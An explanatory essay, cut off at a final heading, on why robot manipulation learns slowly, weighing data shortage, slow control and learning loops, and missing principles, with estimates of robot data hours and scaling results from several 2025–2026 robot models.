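# Why Robots Learn Slowly: Data, Loop Speed or Missing Principles

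## The dispute and how robots learn

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a robot's movements come from a model trained on data rather than from instructions an engineer wrote for each motion. Its hardest problem is manipulation, which means moving and changing objects with hands or grippers. Locomotion, moving the body around, has gone much better. Companies and universities now train robots roughly the way they train chatbots, with large neural networks and as many examples as they can get, but the robots lag far behind the chatbots. Roboticists disagree about why. Some say that robots simply lack data. Others blame slowness, either in the robot's reactions or in the cycle of trying, failing and retraining. Still others suspect that current methods lack a principle that more data of the same kind will not supply.

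Two results from 2026 show how far robotics lags behind AI-assisted mathematics. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, made with the help of Anthropic's AI system Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that he released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Two months earlier, the Californian company Figure had tested its humanoid robots on towels, beds and untidy living rooms in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials.

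### Moravec's paradox

This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

Moravec was generalising from the field's early history, which *The Universal Robot* (1991) describes. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

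Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for both. We overlook these skills because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly, which we failed to notice because "until recently we had no competition to show us up". On this account, chess seems hard only because people are poor at it.

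Moravec also scaled up from the circuitry of the retina to estimate that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion operations per second, or ten thousand of the leading supercomputers of the day. A single AI chip now exceeds that figure many times over. If the estimate was anywhere near right, raw computing power stopped being the main obstacle some time ago.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it rests on a selection effect. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers ignore both groups because neither makes an interesting project. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ, and among those, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines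 must be negatively correlated. Narayanan adds that the paradox has already failed once as a forecast, since computer vision was a standard example of a task that is hard for machines until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012.

This is a good objection to Moravec's paradox as a general law, but AI is still better at proving theorems than at folding towels. Narayanan's essay contains a more useful idea about where such gaps come from. AI gets good at chess because it can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, whereas nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. Mathematics in Lean is like chess because the software accepts or rejects each step without a human judge. Housework has no comparable check, since a person or robot has to fold a towel before anyone can tell whether the fold is good.

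### One towel, from demonstration to movement

A robot's policy is the learned function that turns what the robot senses and any instruction into movements. Training one usually starts with an operator who steers a robot's arms by remote control (teleoperation), making them pick up a towel, fold it and put it down many times. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, likens the work to puppeteering, except that a robot's joint angles can be logged directly. The recording of each run, called a demonstration, contains a few minutes of video from several angles and the exact position history of every motor.

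Demonstrations used to require a heavy laboratory arm that cost about $30,000. The newsletter essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* credits two projects with changing this. ALOHA showed that cheap arms were good enough for delicate two-handed work. A complete mobile kit with four arms now costs little more than the single arm did. UMI removed the need for a robot during recording. A person carries a specially designed tool into any kitchen and does the task with it, and the data transfers to a robot afterwards.

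Next comes behaviour cloning, which means training the policy to copy the recorded movements. Software cuts the demonstrations into a large number N of pairs. Each pair holds an observation o (the camera images, the current joint positions, perhaps the words "fold the towel") and the action a that the operator took at that moment, typically a short run of joint positions. In its simplest form, training adjusts the network's internal numbers θ to make the average squared error as small as possible:

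L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

Here π(oᵢ; θ) is the policy's output for observation i. A known defect of this simple form is that it averages different demonstrations. If half the operators begin with the left corner of the towel and half with the right, the output with the smallest squared error is a reach for the middle, which nobody demonstrated. Many current policies therefore use diffusion, the technique behind image generators. The network starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps until a plausible movement remains, so it can produce a reach for either corner.

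Few developers now start with towel-folding data alone. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, joins a network already trained on images and text to a second network that produces short stretches of movement. The first network already encodes some information about what towels look like and what "fold" means. Developers then pretrain the VLA on mixed data, often from robots with different embodiments (arms, hands and sensors), and post-train it on the specific job.

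When the robot faces a towel, the policy runs in a control loop, repeatedly sensing, computing and moving. Large networks are slow, so some designs split the work. In Figure's *Helix*, a vision-language model processes the scene and the instruction at a slower pace, and a small, fast network turns its output into movements 200 times a second, which leaves five milliseconds for each. Its successor, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, takes in images from head and palm cameras, readings from fingertip touch sensors and the position of the robot's body. It outputs commands for every joint from the legs to the fingers.

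If the towel slips and no operator ever recorded a slipped towel, the policy has no example to copy, and its next movement may make matters worse. The developers can record some recoveries, retrain the policy and try again. This slower cycle is the learning loop. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error against a score for success. That takes many trials, so developers prefer to run them in simulation. Figure trained its low-level balance and walking controller entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel.

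The simulator helps much less with towels. Goldberg explains that this is because manipulation depends on shifting contacts between edges and surfaces, on tiny deformations, and on friction that varies with microscopic roughness. Engineers can hardly measure these, let alone model them, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The loss of performance between simulator and physical machine is called the sim-to-real gap.

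Evaluators usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. A trial counts as zero-shot if the robot had no further training for the home, task or robot body being tested. The term can mislead because a robot that is new to a house may have had plenty of practice handling towels elsewhere.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Researchers who study large networks often summarise progress with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how error falls as data grows. A common form is

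E(N) = A / N^α + F

where N is the amount of data, A and α come from fitting the curve, and F is a floor that no amount of data gets below. The three explanations amount to different bets about this curve.

If the problem is a shortage of data, F is low for most household skills and robots are still near the start of the slope. Performance should improve smoothly with more data, without any new idea. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* takes this position, though it was written by someone from the opposing camp, which favors planning and modular methods. Goldberg also sees a data shortage and estimates that robots are 100,000 years of data behind language models, but does not agree that collecting demonstrations is the quickest remedy. When the start-up Physical Intelligence introduced its policy *π0.5* (2025), it called generalization to new settings and objects the biggest challenge in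 robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. A shortage of varied data would make such generalization difficult.

Error can fall smoothly as data increases and still fall slowly. Halving the error above the floor takes about ten times as much data when α is 0.3, and about a thousand times as much when α is 0.1.

The loop explanation has two versions. The first concerns the control loop. A policy that reacts too late will lose the towel however well its developers trained it, a problem Figure's two-speed design addresses. If slow reactions are the cause, raising the control rate or cutting delays should remove failures with the same training data. The second version concerns the learning loop. In an interview with UC Berkeley News, which The Robot Report ran as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said of teleoperation that "every eight hours of work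 gives you just eight more hours of data". A program that writes proofs can make thousands of attempts in that time. If slow practice is the cause, faster practice should remove the failures.

Faster practice also produces more data, so a robot's improvement with faster practice could fit either explanation. A fair test would compare equal hours of experience, one set gathered in a single batch and the other in many short rounds of trying and retraining. The result would support the learning loop explanation specifically only if the short rounds worked better.

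Those who think a principle is missing expect F to be high for some abilities, whose curves would then stay flat however much data is added. Yann LeCun is the best-known of them. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI. A world model predicts what will happen next, often given an action, so a robot could compare possible movements before making one. Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, instead points to touch as the missing piece, and several academics point to the mathematics of force and motion. Because its supporters disagree about what is missing, this position is harder to refute than the other two.

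A plateau is also hard to confirm. A curve with an exponent of 0.1 looks flat over any range of data that a laboratory can afford, and nobody can collect unlimited data. The main ideas of deep learning, Narayanan notes, were largely in place in the 1980s, and computer vision turned out to need graphics processors to run them on, though for decades it had seemed to need a new idea. A plateau is better evidence for a missing principle when a specific addition, such as a touch sensor or a world model, improves performance with the same amount of data.

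### The debate in Atlanta

Roboticists have argued over this in public for years. In 2019, speakers at ICRA, the field's largest research conference, debated whether the pervasiveness of deep learning impeded scientific insight, according to Robohub's *The future of robotics research*. In May 2025, Goldberg moderated the conference's closing debate in Atlanta, on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech spoke for the motion, and Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University spoke against it.

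Rus argued that physics supplies clean models only for controlled environments. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus put laundry folding among the tasks that no first-principles model can capture. Tedrake brought the most concrete evidence of the day, a two-armed robot with simple grippers that had learned to core and slice apples, adjusting its grip and cuts to their size and firmness. As the team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers had previously programmed by hand. Tedrake joked that watching such demos day after day makes a person believe in data. The result counts against the view that recovery needs a separate principle, but it is only one team's demonstration.

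On the other side, Billard argued that the comparison with language fails because real robot data is scarce, simulation is limited and tasks vary endlessly. Billard also said that a dataset is valuable for the new information it contains, so collecting many similar examples is wasteful. Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Park criticized the cost of collecting data by hand and pointed to the danger of rare events, since a self-driving car that handles more than 99 per cent of situations can still kill someone in the remainder.

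These speeches only partly show what the speakers believed. Grassmann (2025) explains in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* that each speaker had three minutes to pitch an assigned side and then moved gradually towards a personal opinion. The personal opinions were much closer together. Billard granted that data is needed and comes first. Kaelbling treated intelligence as a combination of data and priors (assumptions built in beforehand) and asked only about the proportions. Rus, speaking for data, doubted that transformers, the networks behind chatbots, suit robots at all. Rus preferred state-space models, which carry a running memory from moment to moment and need less data. That is close to saying that a principle is missing. Tedrake and Rus both ended up wanting data and models together, though Tedrake added that it "remains unsettled" which should lead.

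An audience question about synthetic data showed how blurred the line is between data and engineers' knowledge. Simulated demonstrations count as data, but they come from a physics model that engineers wrote, so a team that trains on them is indirectly using what those engineers know.

Wang, who attended and sided against the motion, had the impression that most of the room leaned the same way. That August, *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) set out the debate in *Science Robotics*. Amato and Hutchinson wrote it with Goldberg and every speaker except Kaelbling. In the published accounts of the speeches, nobody offers slow loops as a rival explanation, although Goldberg's complaint about teleoperation comes close.

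### The bitter lesson and the engineers' answer

The case for data draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from March 2019 by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first and was satisfying to do. Then general methods that could use more computation overtook these programs, and the built-in knowledge had become an obstacle. Language models followed the same course after the essay appeared. By the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning, the most common argument for scale in robotics was that it had worked for vision and language, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will Scaling Solve Robotics?* (2024).

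A learner needs some assumptions, so the lesson cannot be to remove them all. Garg, who spoke for data in Atlanta, discusses this in a written sequel, *The age of empiricism in Physical AI*. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued long ago that a learner with no bias, meaning no reason beyond the examples themselves to prefer one generalization over another, can do little more than look up those examples. So the dispute is over what kind of bias to use. An engineer who writes a friction model into a controller rules out every behaviour the model cannot express, which may include the best one if the model is wrong. Garg favours a flexible network with a mild bias toward simple solutions. Garg calls data necessary but leaves open whether it is sufficient, a weaker claim than the motion Garg defended on stage.

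In replying to Sutton, Goldberg agrees with nearly all of his argument. "I accept that this trend will eventually produce general-purpose robots", Goldberg writes, and then asks when. Sutton's argument relied on computation, which gets cheaper every year. Language models also had the internet's text to learn from, but robots have no comparable archive. Their data has to combine video with motor commands, and someone has to produce it.

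Goldberg therefore proposes using "good old-fashioned engineering" to get robots into paid work early. Such a robot combines learned parts with modules based on geometry and physics, for example one that calculates which joint angles will bring the gripper to a given point. Engineers can test, repair or replace each module separately. The robot becomes reliable enough to sell, and the data from its daily work improves it and prepares it for similar tasks. The parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help. In four years the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of robot data, when the largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year.

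Goldberg picks parcel sorting because the task and the surroundings hardly change, but this lack of variety also limits what a policy can learn from 22 years of sorting. He gives two examples of new skills that grew out of earlier work, highway merging for Waymo's robot taxis and package stacking for Ambi, and both are close to the original job. Whether a series of such steps could produce a robot that handles a stranger's laundry depends on how much data a general policy needs and how varied that data has to be.

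## How much data robots have and may need

The best-known estimate of the data shortage is Goldberg's 100,000 years, the time a person would need to get through the data used to train a large vision-language model. The figure describes that model's training data, not how much data robots need. The total covers text and images in Goldberg's editorial, but only text in an interview published by The Robot Report. He does not show how he converted tokens (the fragments of words and images that such models process) into years, but cites "commonly-accepted metrics" and a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence.

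### From words to years

For text, the calculation is easy to reconstruct. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. That makes 390 tokens a minute, or 23,400 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so 100,000 years is 876 million hours, and a reader who never slept would get through

876,000,000 hours × 23,400 tokens per hour ≈ 20 trillion tokens.

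This is a plausible size for a recent model's training set, so Goldberg's figure is reasonable as a measure of text. But it depends on the model chosen. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which the same reader would finish in under 10,000 years.

Goldberg compared this with a single year of teleoperated recordings. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay that redoes Goldberg's calculation, reports that Physical Intelligence collected a similar amount, 10,000 hours, in a year for its first model, π0.

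Datasets have grown quickly since then. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the dataset was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. The dataset had passed half a million hours by April 2026, when Generalist released the successor, GEN-1. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a policy trained on over 100,000 hours, and Alibaba's Qwen team assembled about 38,100 hours from public sources for the model in its *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026).

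| Model | Hours | Years, round the clock | 876 million hours is larger by | Main source of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 times | Devices worn by people |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 times | Devices worn by people |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 times | Handheld grippers, plus robots |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 38,100 | 4.3 | 23,000 times | Human video redrawn with robot arms |
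| π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 times | Robots |

By these numbers, the gap shrank from 100,000-fold to less than 2,000-fold within eight months of Goldberg's editorial. But Goldberg counted video combined with a robot's motor commands, which most of the new hours lack. GEN-1's pretraining data includes no robot data. In the Qwen corpus, 24,808 hours are synthetic robot videos made from 1,933 hours of human video. Another 11,420 hours show robots, but over 3,600 of these come from a simulator. That leaves about 7,800 hours from physical robots, slightly less than the one year of data Goldberg started with.

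Generalist titled a section of its GEN-0 announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Whether that is true depends mostly on how much a robot can learn from recordings of people.

### What an hour is worth

An hour of reading and an hour of handling objects are hard to compare. *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, by the venture-capital firm Wing, points out that a second of video in which a gripper slowly approaches a cup takes up far more bytes than 30 tokens of text but holds much less information.

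*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates how long robots would take to collect as much data as a large language model is trained on. It assumes that a robot records ten frames a second and that each frame is worth one useful token, because successive frames are nearly identical. It then divides the total by ten, because no robot does something informative every second of the day. On those assumptions, an hour of robot time yields 3,600 useful tokens, about as many as a person reads in nine minutes. Matching Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens would take about 70,000 robot-years.

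The essay ends up near Goldberg's figure, even though its target is a tenth as large, because it assumes robot data is worth less. The writer calls the calculation "made-up math", and the result depends almost entirely on the guess that each camera image provides one useful token. An image actually becomes hundreds of tokens, and if a hundred of them were useful, the estimate would fall from 70,000 years to 700.

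In a podcast interview that Wing quotes, Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence compared his company's robot data with the datasets used for multimodal training. He put the difference at "between one and two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times, which is at least a thousand times smaller than Goldberg's gap. If Levine was starting from roughly the 10,000 hours of data used to train π0, closing the gap would take between 100,000 and a million hours. Xiaomi and Generalist already have datasets in that range, though with a different kind of data.

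Hours of robot data also differ greatly. Ambi's 22 years of parcel sorting come to about 193,000 hours, nearly twice Xiaomi's total, but with far less variety. Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers and collection methods and found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume.

All these estimates assume that a robot needs about as much data as a language model did, and nobody has shown that it does. Goldberg expects robots to need more, because their task is more complex. But they might need less, because a VLA starts with what its vision-language model has already learned.

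The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* compares two policies built on the same vision-language model, only one of which also went through large-scale robot pretraining. Both were then trained on the same simulated tasks and tested on altered versions of them. The policy without robot pretraining did as well as the other when the instruction was reworded (88% success against 86%) and nearly as well under new lighting or backgrounds. It did worse when the robot's arm started from an unfamiliar position (45% against 76%) and when the camera was moved (70% against 87%).

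Robots can therefore use much of the knowledge in Goldberg's 100,000 years, but they cannot learn from it how to move an arm, since text hardly contains that knowledge.

People who argue that robots should need much less data usually point to children. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 22,000 waking hours by the fifth birthday, and spends only some of them holding an object. GEN-1's dataset is more than 20 times as long as those 22,000 hours. Moravec would answer that evolution did much of the child's learning beforehand. A child also chooses what to try next and feels the result, which a robot can't do when it learns from someone else's video.

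This comparison would have counted just as heavily against language models. Children learn to talk without reading for 100,000 years, but language models still learned to write by training on far more words than any child hears. Children show that some learner can manage with a few thousand hours a year, but it doesn't follow that behaviour cloning can.

### Teleoperation and mismatched robots

Teleoperation produces the most complete record, since it comes from the same robot body that will later do the work, but it usually lacks the operator's sense of touch. Generalist blames missing force feedback, delays and poor visibility for the slow, halting movements in such data.

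Collecting robot data is also expensive. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year would cost about a billion dollars. If a tenth of their time produced useful data, as the essay assumes, each useful hour would cost over $1,000. Even so, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in one year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*.

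Laboratories can save money by pooling their data. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, combines 60 datasets covering 22 types of robot. But pooled data is messy. When the Qwen team checked whether recorded commands matched the movements that followed, it threw out 81% of the episodes in one group of recordings. It also found datasets that used different joint-angle conventions for the same robot model.

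A deeper problem is that datasets from different robots can record the same movement in different ways. Suppose two arms each move a cup ten centimetres to the right. One dataset may store this as changes in seven joint angles and another as a gripper position measured from the robot's base. The movements look alike on camera, but the numbers measure different things, and a network trained on both has to learn how they relate.

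The Qwen team dealt with this in two steps:

- It gave every robot the same list of 80 numbers, with fixed places for arm joints, gripper position, gripper opening and fingers. A robot without fingers leaves those places empty, and training ignores them.
- It described gripper movements from the camera's point of view, so that movements that look similar also have similar numbers.

The team tested these changes by training policies with and without them on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its data, then measuring how well the policies predicted movements in 154 unfamiliar tasks. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* shows that the error fell steadily as data grew when the robots shared the 80-number layout. Without it, the error in predicting gripper movements was much higher and fluctuated erratically.

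The full method also improved most steadily with more pretraining data in simulated tasks with altered surroundings. With all the data, it reached 50% or 57% success, depending on how the policy controlled the arm. When the surroundings were like those in the training demonstrations, more pretraining data did not clearly improve any version, so tests in those surroundings alone would not have shown the effect.

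In a trial on physical robots, researchers trained one policy on 6,000 demonstrations from one kind of robot and 130 from another, then tested the second robot on four tasks that its own demonstrations did not cover. The policy succeeded in 55% of 40 attempts. A version without the shared layout succeeded in 7.5%, and one without the common description of gripper movement succeeded in 12.5%.

These results partly support both sides of the dispute. A better method improved performance with the same data, as people who suspect a missing principle would hope. But the improvement came from consistent bookkeeping, which is much more modest than a theory of touch or a world model, and once the bookkeeping was consistent, more data helped.

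### Simulators and handheld grippers

A simulator records every position and force exactly and doesn't need an operator for each hour of data. Because simulations don't fully match the real world (the sim-to-real gap), engineers mix simulated demonstrations with real ones. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* cites an experiment on a humanoid that used 10 real demonstrations of a task to produce 1,000 simulated ones. The writer doubts this ratio would hold indefinitely and assumes only ten simulated hours for each real one.

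Handheld grippers such as UMI record the camera view, the path of the gripper and how far its jaws open. The friction and contact are real, and because the robot will use a similar gripper, software only has to calculate the joint angles that would move the robot's hand along the recorded path. But the recordings don't account for the rest of the robot, so they may include motions that a particular arm cannot make, such as the way a person reaches around a cupboard door.

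Xiaomi handles this by training its policy first on the gripper recordings, which cover many everyday settings, and then on a smaller, cleaner set of recordings from several robots. Generalist goes further and pretrains only on data from low-cost devices that people wear. GEN-1 then needed about one hour of robot data for each task the company chose to showcase, and in that hour it had to adapt to both the task and the robot. The company acknowledges that other tasks went less well. Still, needing so little robot data suggests that people can supply most of the experience behind at least some robot skills.

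### Learning from people's hands

The cheapest recordings come from a camera on a person's head. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,362 hours of recordings from 2,087 people, made with 75-gram camera glasses, companies' own headsets and an iPhone on a head strap. Software estimates the head's movement and the position of 21 points on each hand. The recordings contain no robot commands and no force measurements, so a firm grip and a light touch can look the same.

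One of the two main ways to turn such video into robot data is to redraw it, as the Qwen team does. Its software treats the thumb as one jaw of a gripper and a point between the index and middle fingertips as the other. It erases the person's arm, fills in the background and draws a robot arm in the same position. It also slows the movements by a factor of 1.7 to 4, because people work faster than teleoperated robots. Repeating this for 15 robots turned 1,933 hours of video into 24,808.

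Redrawing the human video with 15 different robots adds much less information than the extra hours suggest, because the human behaviour is the same in each version. The redrawn video still helps. In a comparison with equal amounts of training, the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* gives a success rate on the hardest simulated test of 54.7% with robot data alone, 55.0% with raw human video added, and 58.7% with redrawn video added instead.

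The other approach leaves the images unchanged and converts only the movements. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, workshops and factories. It converted each hand pose into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 joints, and described wrist movements relative to the wrist's previous position to remove the effect of the wearer's head movements.

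They tested the policies on five delicate jobs, including separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. After brief training on robot demonstrations of each job, a policy pretrained on 1,000 hours of human video had an average completion score of 0.30, and one pretrained on 20,000 hours had a score of 0.71. The score gives credit for partial success. Leaving out the finger movements made the robot grip tools too weakly or close its hand too early.

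Zheng and colleagues also made a small bridging dataset in which people and robots did similar tasks at the same kind of table, in view of the same cameras. It held about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. A policy trained on both this dataset and the large human one could fold a shirt in 88% of attempts after a single robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations. It failed when either dataset was left out.

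*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, raises the question of how much of this success depends on a robot hand so similar to a human one. Zheng and colleagues offer a partial answer, since human pretraining also helped a robot with three-fingered hands, raising its success rate by over 30 percentage points on both tasks they tried. Another team found a similar benefit in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), where robot performance rose with each increase in human video, from zero to 7,831 hours, while the amount of robot data stayed fixed.

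The EgoVerse study is a useful check because several laboratories ran it on three robots. Adding human data improved performance by up to 30%, but one robot got worse at packing groceries. The researchers suspect that its build forced its operators to use movements unlike those in the human recordings. Eight hours of varied human video alone helped little in the study, but two hours of it helped when combined with two hours of human recordings that matched the robot's task and setting.

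By contrast, EgoScale found that human video helped even without matching recordings. But it used thousands of times as much video as EgoVerse and trained on robot demonstrations afterwards, whereas EgoVerse trained on human and robot data together. Matching recordings may matter most when human data is scarce, though neither experiment tests this directly.

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence studied the conditions under which transfer from human video to robots appears at all. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, large-scale pretraining on varied data from many robots can enable it. If so, robot data and human video are not simple substitutes, because more robot data makes human video more useful. This cannot be the only route, since Generalist's GEN-1 started from human recordings alone. However, those recordings came from devices designed for the purpose, which presumably capture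 movement better than a camera does.

Ordinary internet video is the largest source and the hardest to use. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, or 307 million hours, which is more than a third of his target. Plenty of it shows people cooking and folding laundry, but two-dimensional video does not record the exact positions of their fingers in three dimensions, and Goldberg does not expect computer vision to recover them in the foreseeable future.

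EgoScale weakens this objection, because its robot still learned something from hand positions that were also rough estimates from ordinary video. But its cameras were worn on the head and had a good view of the hands, while a typical cooking video cuts between angles and hides the fingers behind a pan. The Qwen corpus includes 247 hours of unstructured video from which software reconstructed the hand movements, but those recordings came from research collections filmed with wearable cameras, not from YouTube.

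## What more training data buys

Developers measure how much extra data helps by training the same model on different amounts of it and comparing the results. If the error falls along a regular curve, they can estimate how much more data they need before paying for any. Since late 2025, several companies and laboratories have made such comparisons with thousands of hours of recordings, and some have tested the resulting policies on physical robots.

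### Power laws and model size

The simplest useful curve is a power law. Generalist uses this one for GEN-0, the model it trained on 270,000 hours of recordings:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, counted in recorded movements, and L is the model's error in predicting the next action in a particular job after post-training for that job. D_c and α are fitted constants. The formula is the common form A / N^α + F without the floor F, so it assumes that enough data would remove nearly all the error.

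Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^−α, which removes about a fifth of it if α is 0.3. But each doubling requires twice as much new data as the one before. A team that starts with 1,000 hours needs another 1,000 for the first doubling and another 512,000 for the tenth.

Generalist pretrained copies of the model on different fractions of its data, then post-trained each copy on 16 sets of tasks, ranging from building with Lego to packing fast food. More pretraining lowered the error on all 16. Blind comparisons on physical robots showed the same trend in success rates, even with only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came from combining the full pretraining dataset with more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

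Model size also mattered. Versions with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) soon stopped improving during training, which researchers call ossification, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better. A team that had trained only the small model could easily have concluded that more data was useless, when the network was just too small to benefit from it.

Generalist connects this result to Moravec's paradox. Language models also ossify, but at around 10 million parameters, so the company suggests that physical skill needs a much larger network than abstract reasoning does. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two kinds of model trained on very different data. Still, the result gives one reason why earlier, smaller experiments might have missed the benefit of more data.

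### New places and objects

An older study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), examined which kind of extra data helps. The team recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 robot trials. In the two main tasks, a robot poured water from a bottle into a mug or placed a computer mouse on its pad. The team varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately, and always tested the robot on something new.

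The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law as the number of training places and objects grew. Adding demonstrations with the same places and objects soon stopped helping. When the training data covered 8 places with a different object in each, performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations. It levelled off at 800 with 16 places and at 1,600 with 32, or about 50 demonstrations per place. This supports Billard's warning in Atlanta against collecting many similar examples.

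Lin and colleagues then tried this recipe on two new tasks. Four people spent one afternoon recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 settings. In new places, the robot folded a towel in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged a charger in 90%. The towel needed only one fold, from left to right, but the success rate is still high for one afternoon of data collection.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain. Lin and colleagues predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs of places and objects to reach a score of 0.99, but they had tested at most 32. Their curves had no floor because six measurements per curve were too few to estimate one. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar experiment with 1 to 16 kinds of object and compared four types of curve. Curves that flatten out fitted better than a power law on both tasks, although the difference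 on one was tiny.

### Xiaomi's 20,000-hour comparison

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* contains one of the most informative tests on physical robots. Xiaomi pretrained four versions of a 5-billion-parameter VLA on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, then gave each version the same post-training on robot data. A further version was not pretrained on the gripper recordings and started from a vision-language model that had never been trained on movements.

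The robots then had to put away shoes, pack a bag, organize a table and tidy a sofa, in places and with objects they had not seen before. All four tasks appeared in the post-training data, so the test measures how well a familiar skill carries over to a new setting.

The version without pretraining on movements succeeded in 26% of attempts. Pretraining on 2,500 hours of recordings raised this to 53%, and using all 20,000 hours raised it to 75%. The first eighth of the data added more (27 points) than the rest combined (22 points), though the last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, still added 6 points. Pretraining made the biggest difference with shoes, where the robot never succeeded without it and succeeded in 75% of attempts with all the data.

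Xiaomi also trained models with roughly 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters on the full 20,000 hours. They succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of attempts, respectively. Xiaomi names data as the main bottleneck because prediction error varied less between model sizes than between amounts of data. The success rates support this less clearly. Failures fell from 39% with the smallest model to 21% with the largest, which is four times its size, and Xiaomi needed eight times as much data to get nearly the same proportional drop. However, most of the improvement came between 2 and 5 billion parameters, so a still larger model might add little.

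These comparisons all used 20,000 hours because Xiaomi's computing budget was limited. The company trained its final model on more than 100,000 hours but did not repeat the comparisons at that scale, so it is unclear how much the other 80,000 hours contributed.

The final model also shows that pretraining reduces the data a policy needs for a new job. Xiaomi gave it an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations per task to learn to pack a phone, load laundry, refill a printer and pack a box. It succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 with the same demonstrations. The two models differ in design as well as pretraining, so data may not explain the whole gap.

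In a November 2026 experiment, Zhao, Sheng and colleagues separated the effect of new data from that of extra computation. Their paper, *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, describes E2EWAM, a model that predicts upcoming camera views along with the robot's movements. They pretrained versions of it on 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,000 hours of robot data. Every version trained for the same number of steps, so those with less data repeated it more often.

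The researchers then tested five jobs on a physical robot, including folding clothes and plugging in a USB connector, while changing the objects, the backgrounds or, in one job, the speed of a moving platform. Average success rose from 8% with 200 hours of training data to 37% with 3,000. The increase was close to log-linear, with each doubling of the data adding roughly the same amount, about 7.5 percentage points. Xiaomi's robots gained about 7 points per doubling, from a much higher starting level.

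### From 25% failures to 1%

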